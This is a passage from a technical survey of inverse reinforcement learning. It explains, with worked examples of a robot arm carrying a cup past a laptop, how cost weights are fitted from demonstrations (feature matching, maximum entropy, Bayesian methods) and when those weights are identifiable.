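Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a broader result about rules that rank policies by their expected totals under several rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. If any single reward of this kind reproduces the ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So, except in degenerate cases, no such reward can reproduce a ranking by the worst total, by strict priority or by the number of thresholds met. The best next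 step under these rules can depend on the past. For example, the arm should now favour whichever of the laptop and the person it has already passed close to, but a cost computed from its present position is the same in either case.

This result concerns the ranking of all policies. Any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. Skalse and Abate focus on rankings because algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex task, so how the reward orders the other policies matters.

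People may also decline to rank two paths. Under a single cost function, a demonstrator who can't choose between A and B must find them equally good, so improving A from (0, 10) to (0, 9.9) should make them prefer A. But someone who finds the two harms hard to compare may still be unable to choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as a separate answer and learn several scores for each path instead of one. They prove that this makes the fitting problem non-convex, so a search can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

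### Speeding except near the police

A weighted sum of separate features also fails when the effect of one feature depends on another. Consider a driver who speeds except when police are near. Let F be 1 when the car is going fast and 0 otherwise, and let P be 1 when police are near and 0 otherwise. With the cost

c = θ_fast F + θ_police P

speeding changes the cost by θ_fast whether or not police are near. The driver's behaviour requires θ_fast to be negative on an open road and positive beside a police car, and one number can't be both.

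Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a driver of this kind with an average speed of 2.375. Their method, which builds combined features automatically, averaged 2.376. Two linear methods averaged 1.056 and 1.055, close to a random baseline's 1.053. However, the simulator also supplied many irrelevant features, which Levine and colleagues blame for the failure of a related method, so linearity may not explain the whole gap. Average speed can also be misleading, since another method reached 2.538 but often sped near police cars.

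In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun tested a driver who goes as fast as possible but avoids exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of the police. They compared linear methods with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that can learn curves and interactions. When the features were yes-or-no thresholds, the linear methods did only slightly worse than the Gaussian process on the training roads, but much worse on new roads. A designer who tests a linear cost only where the demonstrations took place could easily miss this weakness.

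### What richer features restore, and at what cost

Defenders of the linear form can reply that nonlinear features restore what separate ones rule out. Adding the product FP as a third feature solves the police example:

c = −F + 3FP

Speeding now lowers the cost by 1 on an open road and raises it by 2 near the police.

The same reply applies to the three paths. If the designer squares each cost before adding, A and B each cost 100 and C costs 72, so C is preferred. A designer can also use the larger of the two costs as a feature, or add running totals to the state so that the cost can depend on the past. With a separate feature for every state, a linear function can represent any cost that depends only on the state. Levine and colleagues expect linear methods to do about as well as theirs when good features are already known. A claim that linear costs can't express some preference therefore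 nearly always applies only to a particular set of features.

The designer still has to find the right features. If C had cost (8, 8), squaring wouldn't have helped, since 64 + 64 is more than 100. Cubes would also have failed, at 1,024 against 1,000, but fourth powers would have worked, at 8,192 against 10,000. Choi and Kim note in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is often difficult to specify by hand features that make the true reward linear.

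A designer who doesn't know which combinations matter can include them all, but the list grows quickly. Four cup features, with their six pairwise products and four squares, need 14 weights, and thirty features would need 495. Thresholds add even more. In another experiment by Levine and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid of 32 by 32 cells containing coloured objects. Four distances, each with 32 thresholds, give 128 yes-or-no features. Let A be 1 within three cells of one colour, and B be 1 within two cells of another. The agent likes being near both colours but dislikes being near the first alone, and a cost of A − 2AB expresses this with two weights. But a designer who included every pairwise product to be sure of having AB would have 8,256 weights to fit, about eight times the number of cells in the grid.

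Demonstrations have to determine all these weights. From 16 example paths of eight steps each, the Gaussian process learned a reward that performed as well as the true one. Those paths contain only 128 steps, so a linear learner with 8,256 weights could fit them in many ways. A prior that favours weights of zero reduces the problem but adds no evidence about situations missing from the demonstrations. If police are near for 2% of a 100-minute drive, only two minutes bear on the weight for speeding near them.

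More flexible models, including neural networks, can learn interactions between features without being given a list of feature products. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) uses a Gaussian process to make rewards more expressive, but reports that computation becomes heavy as the number of features grows.

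## Fitting the weights to demonstrations

Suppose a designer has settled on two features for the cup task, one for the table and one for the laptop, both measured so that lower is better. The arm can take three paths. Path A has feature totals of (1, 3), with the table first, path B has (2, 1) and path C has (4, 0). Over many runs, a demonstrator takes A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. The demonstrator's average totals are

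table: 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.2

laptop: 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.2

All three paths have the same cost only when both weights are zero. A learner that treats every demonstration as optimal would therefore infer that the demonstrator cares about neither feature. Fitting methods avoid this by requiring something weaker than optimality.

### Matching the demonstrated features

Abbeel and Ng look for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the demonstrator's, and treat the weights as a means of finding it. If μ_dem stands for the demonstrated averages, then for any weights θ

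|θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_dem| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_dem‖

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. If θ has length at most 1 and the two sets of averages are within ε of each other, the policy's expected cost is within ε of the demonstrator's. This holds for every such θ, including the demonstrator's own, so the learner can perform as well as the demonstrator without ever finding out what the weights are.

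The simpler of their two algorithms works as follows:

1. Start with any policy, and record its feature expectations as the current match.
2. Subtract the demonstrated averages from the current match, and use the differences as weights. A feature that the current behaviour has too much of becomes costly.
3. Find the lowest-cost policy under these weights, and compute its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from the current match to the new policy's feature expectations. The point on it closest to the demonstrated averages becomes the new match.
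5. Repeat from step 2 until the distance to the demonstrated averages is at most ε.

Each point on the line in step 4 corresponds to a policy in which a weighted coin toss at the start of a run determines how the policy behaves for the whole run.

Starting from path A, subtracting the demonstrator's (2.2, 1.2) from A's (1, 3) gives the weights (−1.2, 1.8). Under these weights A costs 4.2, B costs −0.6 and C costs −4.8, so the planner returns C. The point on the line from A to C closest to (2.2, 1.2) is halfway along, at (2.5, 1.5), and the new weights are (0.3, 0.3). Now B costs 0.9 and the other two cost 1.2, so the planner returns B. Moving 60% of the way from (2.5, 1.5) to B matches the demonstrator's (2.2, 1.2) exactly. The resulting policy takes B on 60% of runs and splits the rest equally between A and C, as the demonstrator does.

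That may not be what the owner of the laptop wants. If the demonstrator took A and C by mistake, the robot now makes the same mistakes equally often. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a designer inspect the policies the algorithm finds and pick one, since at least one of them must do as well as the demonstrator, to within ε, under the true weights. Here the designer would probably pick B.

Their other algorithm replaces step 2 with a search for the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. With four features between 0 and 1, it takes about 4,060 demonstrations for their bound to guarantee, with 95% probability, a loss of no more than a tenth of the largest possible total. The bound covers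 the worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer demonstrations.

In the grid experiment, where moves went astray 30% of the time, the algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more or never reached that level. The algorithm needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which blocks of the grid carried rewards, which is some evidence that irrelevant features increase the number of demonstrations needed.

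In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the traffic, and could change lanes or leave the road. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy for each style by eye, and each policy resembled the demonstrated style. For example, the careful driver spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane, and the learned policy spent 60.4% there.

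In two of the styles, the driver was in a collision at 6% of time steps. One driver swerved back onto the road to hit cars, while the other stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. Written as costs, the collision weight was −0.108 for the swerving driver, the largest in magnitude of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng report for that style. For the middle-lane driver it was −0.009, compared with −0.813 for being in the middle lane. The weights therefore distinguished a driver who wanted collisions from one who was indifferent to them, although both crashed equally often. Abbeel and Ng think the weights generally make sense, but their theory guarantees only the behaviour, and other weights could have produced the same driving.

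*Maximum-margin planning* aims for a single cost function. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) looked for weights under which the demonstrated path costs less than every alternative by a required margin, and applied the method to route planning for outdoor robots. The margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration, as Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006) explain in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. If the demonstrator had only ever taken B, and the required margin were 1 for both A and C, the smallest suitable weights would be (1, 1). But if the demonstrator sometimes takes A and sometimes B, no weights can meet every requirement, because each path would have to cost less than the other. A learner can tolerate some violations, but the method doesn't explain why they happen.

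### Maximum entropy

With three paths, only one mixture has the demonstrated averages. If we add a fourth path, D, with totals of (2.5, 1.5), then taking B on 60% of runs and D on 40% also gives (2.2, 1.2), as do many mixtures of all four. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture with the greatest *entropy*, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), which is larger the more evenly the probability is spread. They argue that any other choice would favour some paths without a basis in the feature averages.

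To maximise the entropy while keeping the averages fixed, attach a multiplier θ to the feature constraint and a multiplier λ to the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero gives

−log P(ξ) − 1 − θ·Φ(ξ) − λ = 0

and therefore

P(ξ) = exp(−θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(−θ·Φ) over all available paths. The multipliers on the features are the cost weights. Paths with equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7.

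This is the *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* model with its *rationality coefficient* β set to 1. The general model makes P(ξ) proportional to exp(−β·cost), so behaviour is random at β = 0 and nearly optimal when β is large. Since β appears only as a multiplier of θ, assuming β = 2 would halve the fitted weights and leave every prediction unchanged.

Fitting means finding the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of a demonstration is

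L(θ) = −θ·μ_dem − log Z(θ)

Differentiating log Z(θ) gives minus the average features that the model predicts, so

gradient of L = E_θ[Φ] − μ_dem

The learner raises a feature's weight when the model predicts more of that feature than the demonstrator produced, and lowers it when the model predicts less. At the best fit, the model's average for each feature equals the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too. When actions have deterministic outcomes, every local maximum of L is a global maximum, and gradient ascent with small steps leads to the best fit.

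For the three original paths, a learner that starts at zero and adds the gradient to the weights at each step makes this progress:

| Step | Weights (table, laptop) | P(A), P(B), P(C) | Predicted features | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (2.33, 1.33) | (0.133, 0.133) |
| 1 | (0.13, 0.13) | 0.32, 0.36, 0.32 | (2.32, 1.32) | (0.118, 0.118) |
| 10 | (0.80, 0.80) | 0.24, 0.53, 0.24 | (2.24, 1.24) | (0.036, 0.036) |
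| 20 | (1.02, 1.02) | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | (2.21, 1.21) | (0.010, 0.010) |
| Limit | (1.10, 1.10) | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | (2.20, 1.20) | (0, 0) |

The limit also follows from algebra. B is three times as likely as A, so A must cost ln 3 more than B, and the same is true of C:

−θ_table + 2θ_laptop = ln 3

2θ_table − θ_laptop = ln 3

The solution is θ = (ln 3, ln 3), or about (1.10, 1.10). B then costs 3.30, and A and C cost 4.39 each. A robot that plans with these weights takes B every time, even though under the model the demonstrator takes B only 60% of the time.

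Real problems have too many paths to list. With five options at each of 20 moves, there are about 95 trillion. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the goal. At each state, they multiply exp(−cost) for each available action by the total already computed for the next state, then add up the results. Each action's probability is its share of that sum. A forward pass from the start then gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over all states gives E_θ[Φ].

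### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The 22 features counted a route's miles by road type, by speed level and by number of lanes, and its turns by kind. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on 7,403 trips, giving each method the start and the destination. One competing method, the action-by-action model, applied the Boltzmann formula to each turn separately instead of to whole routes.

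| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched over at least 90% of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, no learning | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

On average, the model correctly predicted 78.8% of a route's distance, and it closely matched just over half the trips. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) mistakenly describes this result as predicting nearly 80% of paths correctly. The 78.8% is 6.4 percentage points higher than the result of always picking the fastest route, which already explains most of what taxi drivers do.

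The learned weights are easy to read because Ziebart and colleagues converted them into seconds of driving. Each additional road segment, for example, counts as 1.4 seconds, which penalizes routes made up of many short streets. The features did not include time of day or weather, so the model could not represent a driver who avoids a road only at rush hour. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues also predicted a driver's next turn, and used the first part of a route to predict the destination.

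*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) addresses the same problem at a global scale and reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality. According to Rawat and Rust, the model has 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips.

### Keeping a distribution over weights

Maximum entropy describes uncertainty about which path the demonstrator will take, but it still returns one weight vector. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning also describes uncertainty about the weights. It starts with a prior over θ and updates it with Bayes' theorem:

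P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | θ) × P(θ)

Suppose a learner starts with equal probabilities on three weight vectors: (1, 0) for someone who cares only about the table, (0, 1) for someone who cares only about the laptop, and (1, 1) for someone who cares about both. It is then given one run along B. With β = 1, the probability of B is 0.58 under (1, 1) and 0.26 under each of the others. The updated probabilities, called the *posterior*, are about 53% for (1, 1) and 24% for each of the others. After five runs in the usual proportions, one along A, three along B and one along C, the posterior on (1, 1) is 91%. Maximum entropy would fit the weights (1.10, 1.10) to those five runs, and the same weights to five thousand runs in the same proportions.

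Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the approach with a separate reward for each state. They also proved that the policy with the lowest expected cost is the one that is optimal for the average weights, because expected cost is linear in the weights: E[θ·μ(π)] = E[θ]·μ(π). A robot that has to guard against the worst plausible weights needs the whole posterior, since the average doesn't show how high the cost could be.

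*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) uses a short list of candidate weights, which makes the posterior easy to calculate. But weights missing from the list have zero probability whatever the data. Alternatively, the weights can be sampled. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a sampler that proposes a change to the current weights, solves the planning problem under the new ones, and uses the resulting likelihood to decide whether to accept the change. The weights it visits approximate the posterior. Solving a planning problem for every proposal is slow, so Ramachandran and Amir keep the current optimal policy and update it when the reward changes.

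Other researchers use only the most probable weights. Choi and Kim (2011) showed that most earlier algorithms also find the most probable weights under a suitable prior and likelihood. For instance, Ng and Russell's original method corresponds to a prior that favours rewards near zero, if the learner is given the expert's complete and optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average because the posterior typically has several peaks, and the highest may contain little of the total probability.

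In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) observe that methods that have reached real-world scale generally learn a single reward function. They consider this a problem because demonstrations are limited, and because different rewards can explain the same behaviour however many demonstrations there are. Their method avoids most of the planning by inferring the long-run value of each action and then calculating the reward from those values in one step. It is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels. With four hand-designed features, the older sampling methods may well be enough.

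### Mistakes or hidden reasons

Economists derived the same choice probabilities from a different account of behaviour. In a *discrete choice model*, a person picks one option from a list and always picks the best. The researcher sees only part of what makes an option good, so a path's value to the person is

U(ξ) = −θ·Φ(ξ) + ε(ξ)

where the person knows ε and the researcher doesn't. If the ε terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the person takes each path with probability proportional to exp(−cost/σ), where σ sets the spread of the distribution. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/σ. Rawat and Rust trace the formula to Daniel McFadden's work on single choices in 1973 and Rust's extension to sequences of choices in 1987.

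Both accounts give the same weights for the cup data but imply different behavior for the robot. If A and C were mistakes, the demonstrator's average cost is 3.74, and a robot that always takes B does better, at 3.30. But the demonstrator may have had good reasons for taking A or C, perhaps because a colleague was leaning over the table. In that case ε is part of the cost. If ε averages zero for each path, the demonstrator's average cost net of ε is −ln(Σ exp(−θ·Φ)) = 2.79, so the robot that always takes B does worse than the demonstrator. The frequencies alone can't show which account is right, but asking the demonstrator why they took A might.

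Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method measures the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes any randomness in the environment. When actions have uncertain results, this biases the model towards risky choices. Rawat and Rust therefore base the equivalence between the two fields on a 2010 version that counts only the randomness in the person's choices. The two versions coincide when actions have predictable results, as in a road network or with an arm that moves as commanded.

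Economists also use linearity to avoid repeated planning. Hotz and Miller's 1993 method estimates the probability of each action directly from the data and computes the expected future total of each feature once. Fitting the weights is then much like an ordinary regression on those totals. With four features, the learner solves five systems of linear equations in all, whereas maximum entropy solves a planning problem at every gradient step. The resulting weights are noisier, because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into them.

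### Similar paths and the duplicates problem

The Boltzmann model compares the demonstrated path with the other available paths, so the fitted weights depend on which alternatives are included. Suppose a planner generates n versions of B that differ by a few millimetres and have the same feature totals. If the demonstrator still takes some version of B on 60% of runs, the best fit is θ = ln(3/n) for both features.

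| Versions of B in the list | Weight on each feature | Lowest-cost path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | B |
| 2 | 0.41 | B |
| 3 | 0 | All tie |
| 4 | −0.29 | A and C |

With four versions, the fitted weights imply that the demonstrator wants both features to be high, and the robot takes the paths that the demonstrator usually avoided. Adding a high-cost path has the opposite effect. If the list contains one version of B plus path D, which the demonstrator never takes, the weights rise from 1.10 to 1.50.

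Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes, two of which share their first road and split later. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others, and it can give different probabilities for the return trip. They consider this a defect. But if the two routes that share a road are nearly identical, the action-by-action model's probabilities may be closer to what people do.

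In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this with online volunteers who chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When the only good options were one path on the left and an equally long one on the right, 47.5% chose the left. Another 37 people saw the same left path with three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model keeps the ratio of any two paths' probabilities fixed, so it predicts that the left path's share would fall to 23%, but 41% chose it.

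Their alternative, LESS, divides each path's Boltzmann score by its total similarity to all the available paths:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−cost(ξ)) / Σ similarity(ξ, ξ′)

Similarity is highest for paths with identical features and falls as their features differ more. If it is 1 for identical features and 0 for all others, any number of versions of B counts as one option, and the cup weights return to 1.10. In the study, LESS treated the three right-hand paths as one option and predicted 47.5% for the left. That is closer to the observed share than 23%, but with 37 people the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the true share could be well below the LESS prediction. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

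Features now determine both what a path costs and which paths count as similar. All four good paths in the study had the same length. If length were the only feature, LESS would treat them as one option and divide the probability equally, giving the left path 25%. It needs a feature such as average sideways position to tell left from right, even if the person doesn't care about position. In a simulation, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues hid two such features from the learner, and LESS still inferred the weights better than the Boltzmann model did. However, they had generated the demonstrations with LESS, and they acknowledge that this may explain the result.

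They also asked 12 people to guide a real arm carrying a mug, and repeated the inference with ten different random samples of alternative paths. In the laptop-avoidance task, LESS gave more consistent estimates from a single demonstration than the Boltzmann model when the samples contained 10, 30 or 100 paths. With 300 or 1,000 paths, the difference disappeared. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The participants' true weights were unknown, so the experiment couldn't show which model was more accurate, and a designer with plenty of computing power might reasonably just use a larger sample.

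### Paths the demonstrator could not take

A learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

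The same thing can happen with the cup. Suppose a stiff joint leaves the demonstrator only two paths, with totals of (5, 5) and (6, 6), and they take the better one, (5, 5). The learner's model leaves out the joint and lists the options as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5). The demonstrator appears to have picked the worst of the three, so the likelihood keeps rising as the weights become more negative, and the learner infers the opposite of the truth. Adding (6, 6) to the list keeps the weights finite, but they still have the wrong sign, with a best fit of about −0.22 for each feature.

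Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grids with lava, drawing the human's and the robot's lists of options at random. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the human's real options. The typical loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs often changed too little to alter its behaviour. The average loss was 2.06 when each list had paths the other lacked and only the robot's list included the best path. The average was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all the human's options plus the best path, which was unavailable to the human. A few very bad cases, with losses up to 24.7, account for much of the difference.

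Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short, so that the demonstrated path is less likely to look like the worst one available. But the robot's list was already too long in the peanut example and in their most realistic test. In that test, the simulated human considered only paths that reached the goal, all of which crossed some lava. The robot's list also included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Because the human hadn't taken that path, the robot inferred badly wrong weights and lost 0.67 in reward. A longer list helps when the robot has overlooked something the person could do, but hurts when it adds paths the person couldn't take or never considered.

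## Which weights the demonstrations determine, and what follows in a new setting

Even if the designer has chosen the right features, and the learner has unlimited demonstrations and knows which paths the demonstrator could take, some weights may be impossible to recover because different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. A weight is *identifiable* if enough demonstrations of the available kind would determine it. The robot can use any of several equally good fits in the kitchen where the demonstrations took place, but the choice can matter a great deal in another kitchen.

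### Different weights, same behaviour

If the learner only requires the demonstrator to be optimal, zero weights fit any demonstrations, but the Boltzmann model rules them out unless the demonstrator chooses at random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. If the assumed objective includes a suitable bonus for randomness, such as entropy, planning with any reward that fits the demonstrations reproduces the demonstrated behaviour.

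Doubling β and halving the weights changes neither the Boltzmann model's predictions nor the ranking of the paths. The choice of β can still affect what the robot does if the designer later adds a known charge, such as 3 units for the electricity that a detour uses. If the learned cost favours the detour by 4 units at β = 1, the robot still takes it. At β = 2 the advantage is only 2 units, so the robot goes straight. The examples below fix β at 1.

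Demonstrations can't determine the weight of a feature whose total is the same on every path. For example, if a person sits at the far end of the room throughout, every path might have the same total closeness to the person, say 3. The weight then adds 3θ_person to the cost of every path, and this term cancels in the Boltzmann formula. A learner that starts the weight at zero and follows the gradient leaves it there, and a reader could mistake that zero for evidence that the demonstrator doesn't mind hot coffee near people. A Bayesian learner with independent priors returns its prior for that weight.

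Two features can also vary in step. Suppose the laptop sits on the table, so that lower paths are also closer to it, and on every available path the laptop closeness equals 5 minus the height h above the table. Then

θ_table h + θ_laptop (5 − h) = (θ_table − θ_laptop) h + 5θ_laptop

The last term is the same for every path, so the demonstrations determine only the difference between the two weights. A demonstrator with a weight of 3 on the table and 2 on the laptop behaves exactly like one with weights of 1 and 0, who doesn't care about the laptop. Gradient ascent from zero converges to 0.5 for the table and −0.5 for the laptop, because every step that raises one weight lowers the other by the same amount. These weights reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, but the negative laptop weight implies that the demonstrator wants the cup near the laptop.

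Demonstrations can leave a weight undetermined even when its feature varies from step to step. Suppose the arm always lifts the cup from a height of 0.1 m to a shelf at 0.3 m, and the designer includes the change in height at each step as a feature. A path through 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m has changes of 0.1 and 0.1, while a path through 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 m has changes of 0.4 and −0.2. Both add up to 0.2, as does every other path between the same endpoints, because the intermediate heights cancel. A weight of −10 lowers the cost of each upward step and raises the cost of each downward step, but it adds −2 to the total for every path, so it doesn't affect which path has the lowest cost.

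### Potential shaping

The same cancellation works for any quantity that depends only on the state. Let η(s) be such a quantity, known as a *potential*. *Potential shaping* adds

η(s) − γη(s′)

to the cost of moving from state s to state s′. Over an endless task with discounting, these additions sum to η(s₀), the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change. Shaping therefore alters the cost of individual steps without altering which policy is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999.

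The change in height is the case where η is minus the height and γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, an early rise counts for more than a late one, so the plain change in height no longer cancels, but 0.9 times the next height minus the present height does. Cancellation also depends on the endpoints. For tasks of fixed length, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the potential vary from step to step but sets it to zero after the last one, so that the total depends only on the start. If the demonstrator could choose between a high shelf and a low one, the total change in height would differ between paths, and we could learn something about the weight on that feature from the choice.

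Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much shaping leaves undetermined when the cost can be any table with one entry per state and action. They assume that the demonstrator trades cost against randomness in each choice of action. For any expected future costs J(s) that one cares to write down, exactly one table produces the observed policy π:

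c(s, a) = −(1/β) log π(a|s) + J(s) − γ E[J(s′)]

The demonstrations supply the first term. The other two form a shaping term, in which J can be anything. In a grid of 36 cells with four moves, the table has 144 entries. The four probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so a policy supplies three numbers per cell, or 108 in all, and 36 remain free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with an equivalent result from 2002. *Fast Rates* adds that the cost of anything the demonstrator never reaches is also free.

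### Fewer features, less ambiguity

A linear cost can't represent every table. With four features, shaping creates ambiguity only if some weighting of those four features is itself a shaping term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this into a test that a designer can run before collecting any data, provided the dynamics are known. Let Φ be a matrix with one row per state and action and one column per feature, so that Φθ lists all the costs. The columns of a second matrix, E − γP, generate every shaping term: E picks out the potential of the present state, and P averages the potential over possible next states. A third matrix, Ψ, has one column for each safety constraint, meaning a limit on the average amount of something, such as time spent near the laptop. The demonstrator's cost is identifiable if

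rank[Φ, E − γP, Ψ] = rank Φ + rank[E − γP, Ψ]

where the rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent of one another. In words, no weighting of the features equals a shaping term plus a combination of constraint costs, unless it makes the cost zero everywhere. Knowing the cost also gives the weights, except where features duplicate each other. If a designer includes the same distance in metres and in centimetres, no data can divide the weight between them.

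The constraints need their own term because a demonstrator at a limit can't reveal how much further they would like to go. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-action example, adapted here to the cup. A short path past the laptop is 2 units better than the alternative, but a house rule allows it on at most 75% of runs. The demonstrator therefore takes it on 75% of runs instead of the 88% they would choose without the rule. A learner that ignores the rule infers an advantage of ln 3, or about 1.10. A learner that knows the rule can conclude only that the advantage is at least 1.10, since any larger advantage would lead to the same 75%.

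Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also tested the condition in a grid of 36 cells with limits on the time spent in two regions. One learner had a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells, and its features passed the rank test. Another had a feature for every cell and failed, because it could imitate a constraint by adjusting the weights of the cells the constraint covers. Both matched the expert almost perfectly while the limits applied. After the researchers lifted the limits, the first learner's loss was still practically zero and the second's was only 0.0017. Learners that ignored the limits during training had much larger losses, 0.29 with 20 features and 0.59 with 36.

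Adding a feature can only make the test harder to pass, because it adds possible weightings without ruling out any earlier ones. But the test assumes that the true cost is a weighted sum of the included features. If the designer drops the laptop feature from the example where height and closeness vary in step, the demonstrations determine a unique weight of exactly 1 on height, although the demonstrator's real weights are (3, 2). The fitted cost will be wrong as soon as the laptop moves, because it omits closeness to the laptop.

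### Demonstrations in more than one setting

Moving the laptop can also resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the demonstrator carries the cup again with the laptop on a high shelf, so closeness now equals 1 plus the height. The cost becomes (θ_table + θ_laptop)h + θ_laptop, and the new demonstrations determine the sum of the weights. If the sum is 5 and the earlier difference was 1, the weights must be (3, 2).

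Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition for two experts who share a reward but face different dynamics or discount factors. Provided that no feature is a combination of the others, the weights are identifiable if

Φθ = (E − γ₁P₁)η₁ = (E − γ₂P₂)η₂

has no solution except zero. In other words, no weighting of the features may be a shaping term in both settings at once. (Rolland and colleagues write this as a matrix having rank 2S + d, with S states and d features. If some weighting of the features gives the same number everywhere, a rank one lower is enough to recover the reward up to a constant.)

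Rolland and colleagues give the example of a firm that decides how much to invest. The model has 400 states and 20 actions, and the firm's productivity fluctuates at random whatever the firm does. A reward that depends only on productivity can't affect any decision, so no number of experts would identify an unrestricted reward table. With two experts, the relevant matrix has rank 552, short of the 799 required. Rolland and colleagues then restrict the reward to three features: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. That replaces 8,000 unknown entries with three unknown weights, and the rank rises to 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3. The true reward in the model was a weighted sum of those three features by construction, whereas a real firm might also care about its reputation or its staff.

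Passing a rank test isn't enough when data are limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes two experts who both want to be in one of two states. The first expert's actions don't affect the next state, and the second's have a tiny effect in one case. The rank test passes however tiny that effect is, yet the opposite of the true reward explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. A planner using this reversed reward does badly in a third setting where actions matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with the angles between the two settings' sets of shaping terms. When an important angle is close to zero, the second setting adds little information, and separating the candidate rewards takes much more data.

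### Equal fits that diverge

The table below compares three weight vectors for the cup. The four original paths have height and closeness totals of (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). In a new kitchen with the laptop in a different place, the robot can take path X, with totals of (1, 4), or path Y, with totals of (2, 0).

| Weights (table, laptop) | Costs of the four original paths | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Robot takes |
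|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2), the demonstrator's own | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 11 | 6 | Y |
| (1, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | X |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | X |

Neighbouring paths differ by 1 in every row of the second column, so all three vectors make identical predictions in the original kitchen. In the new kitchen, the robot that learned by gradient ascent from zero takes X, which is 5 units worse under the demonstrator's weights. More demonstrations in the original kitchen would not have prevented this.

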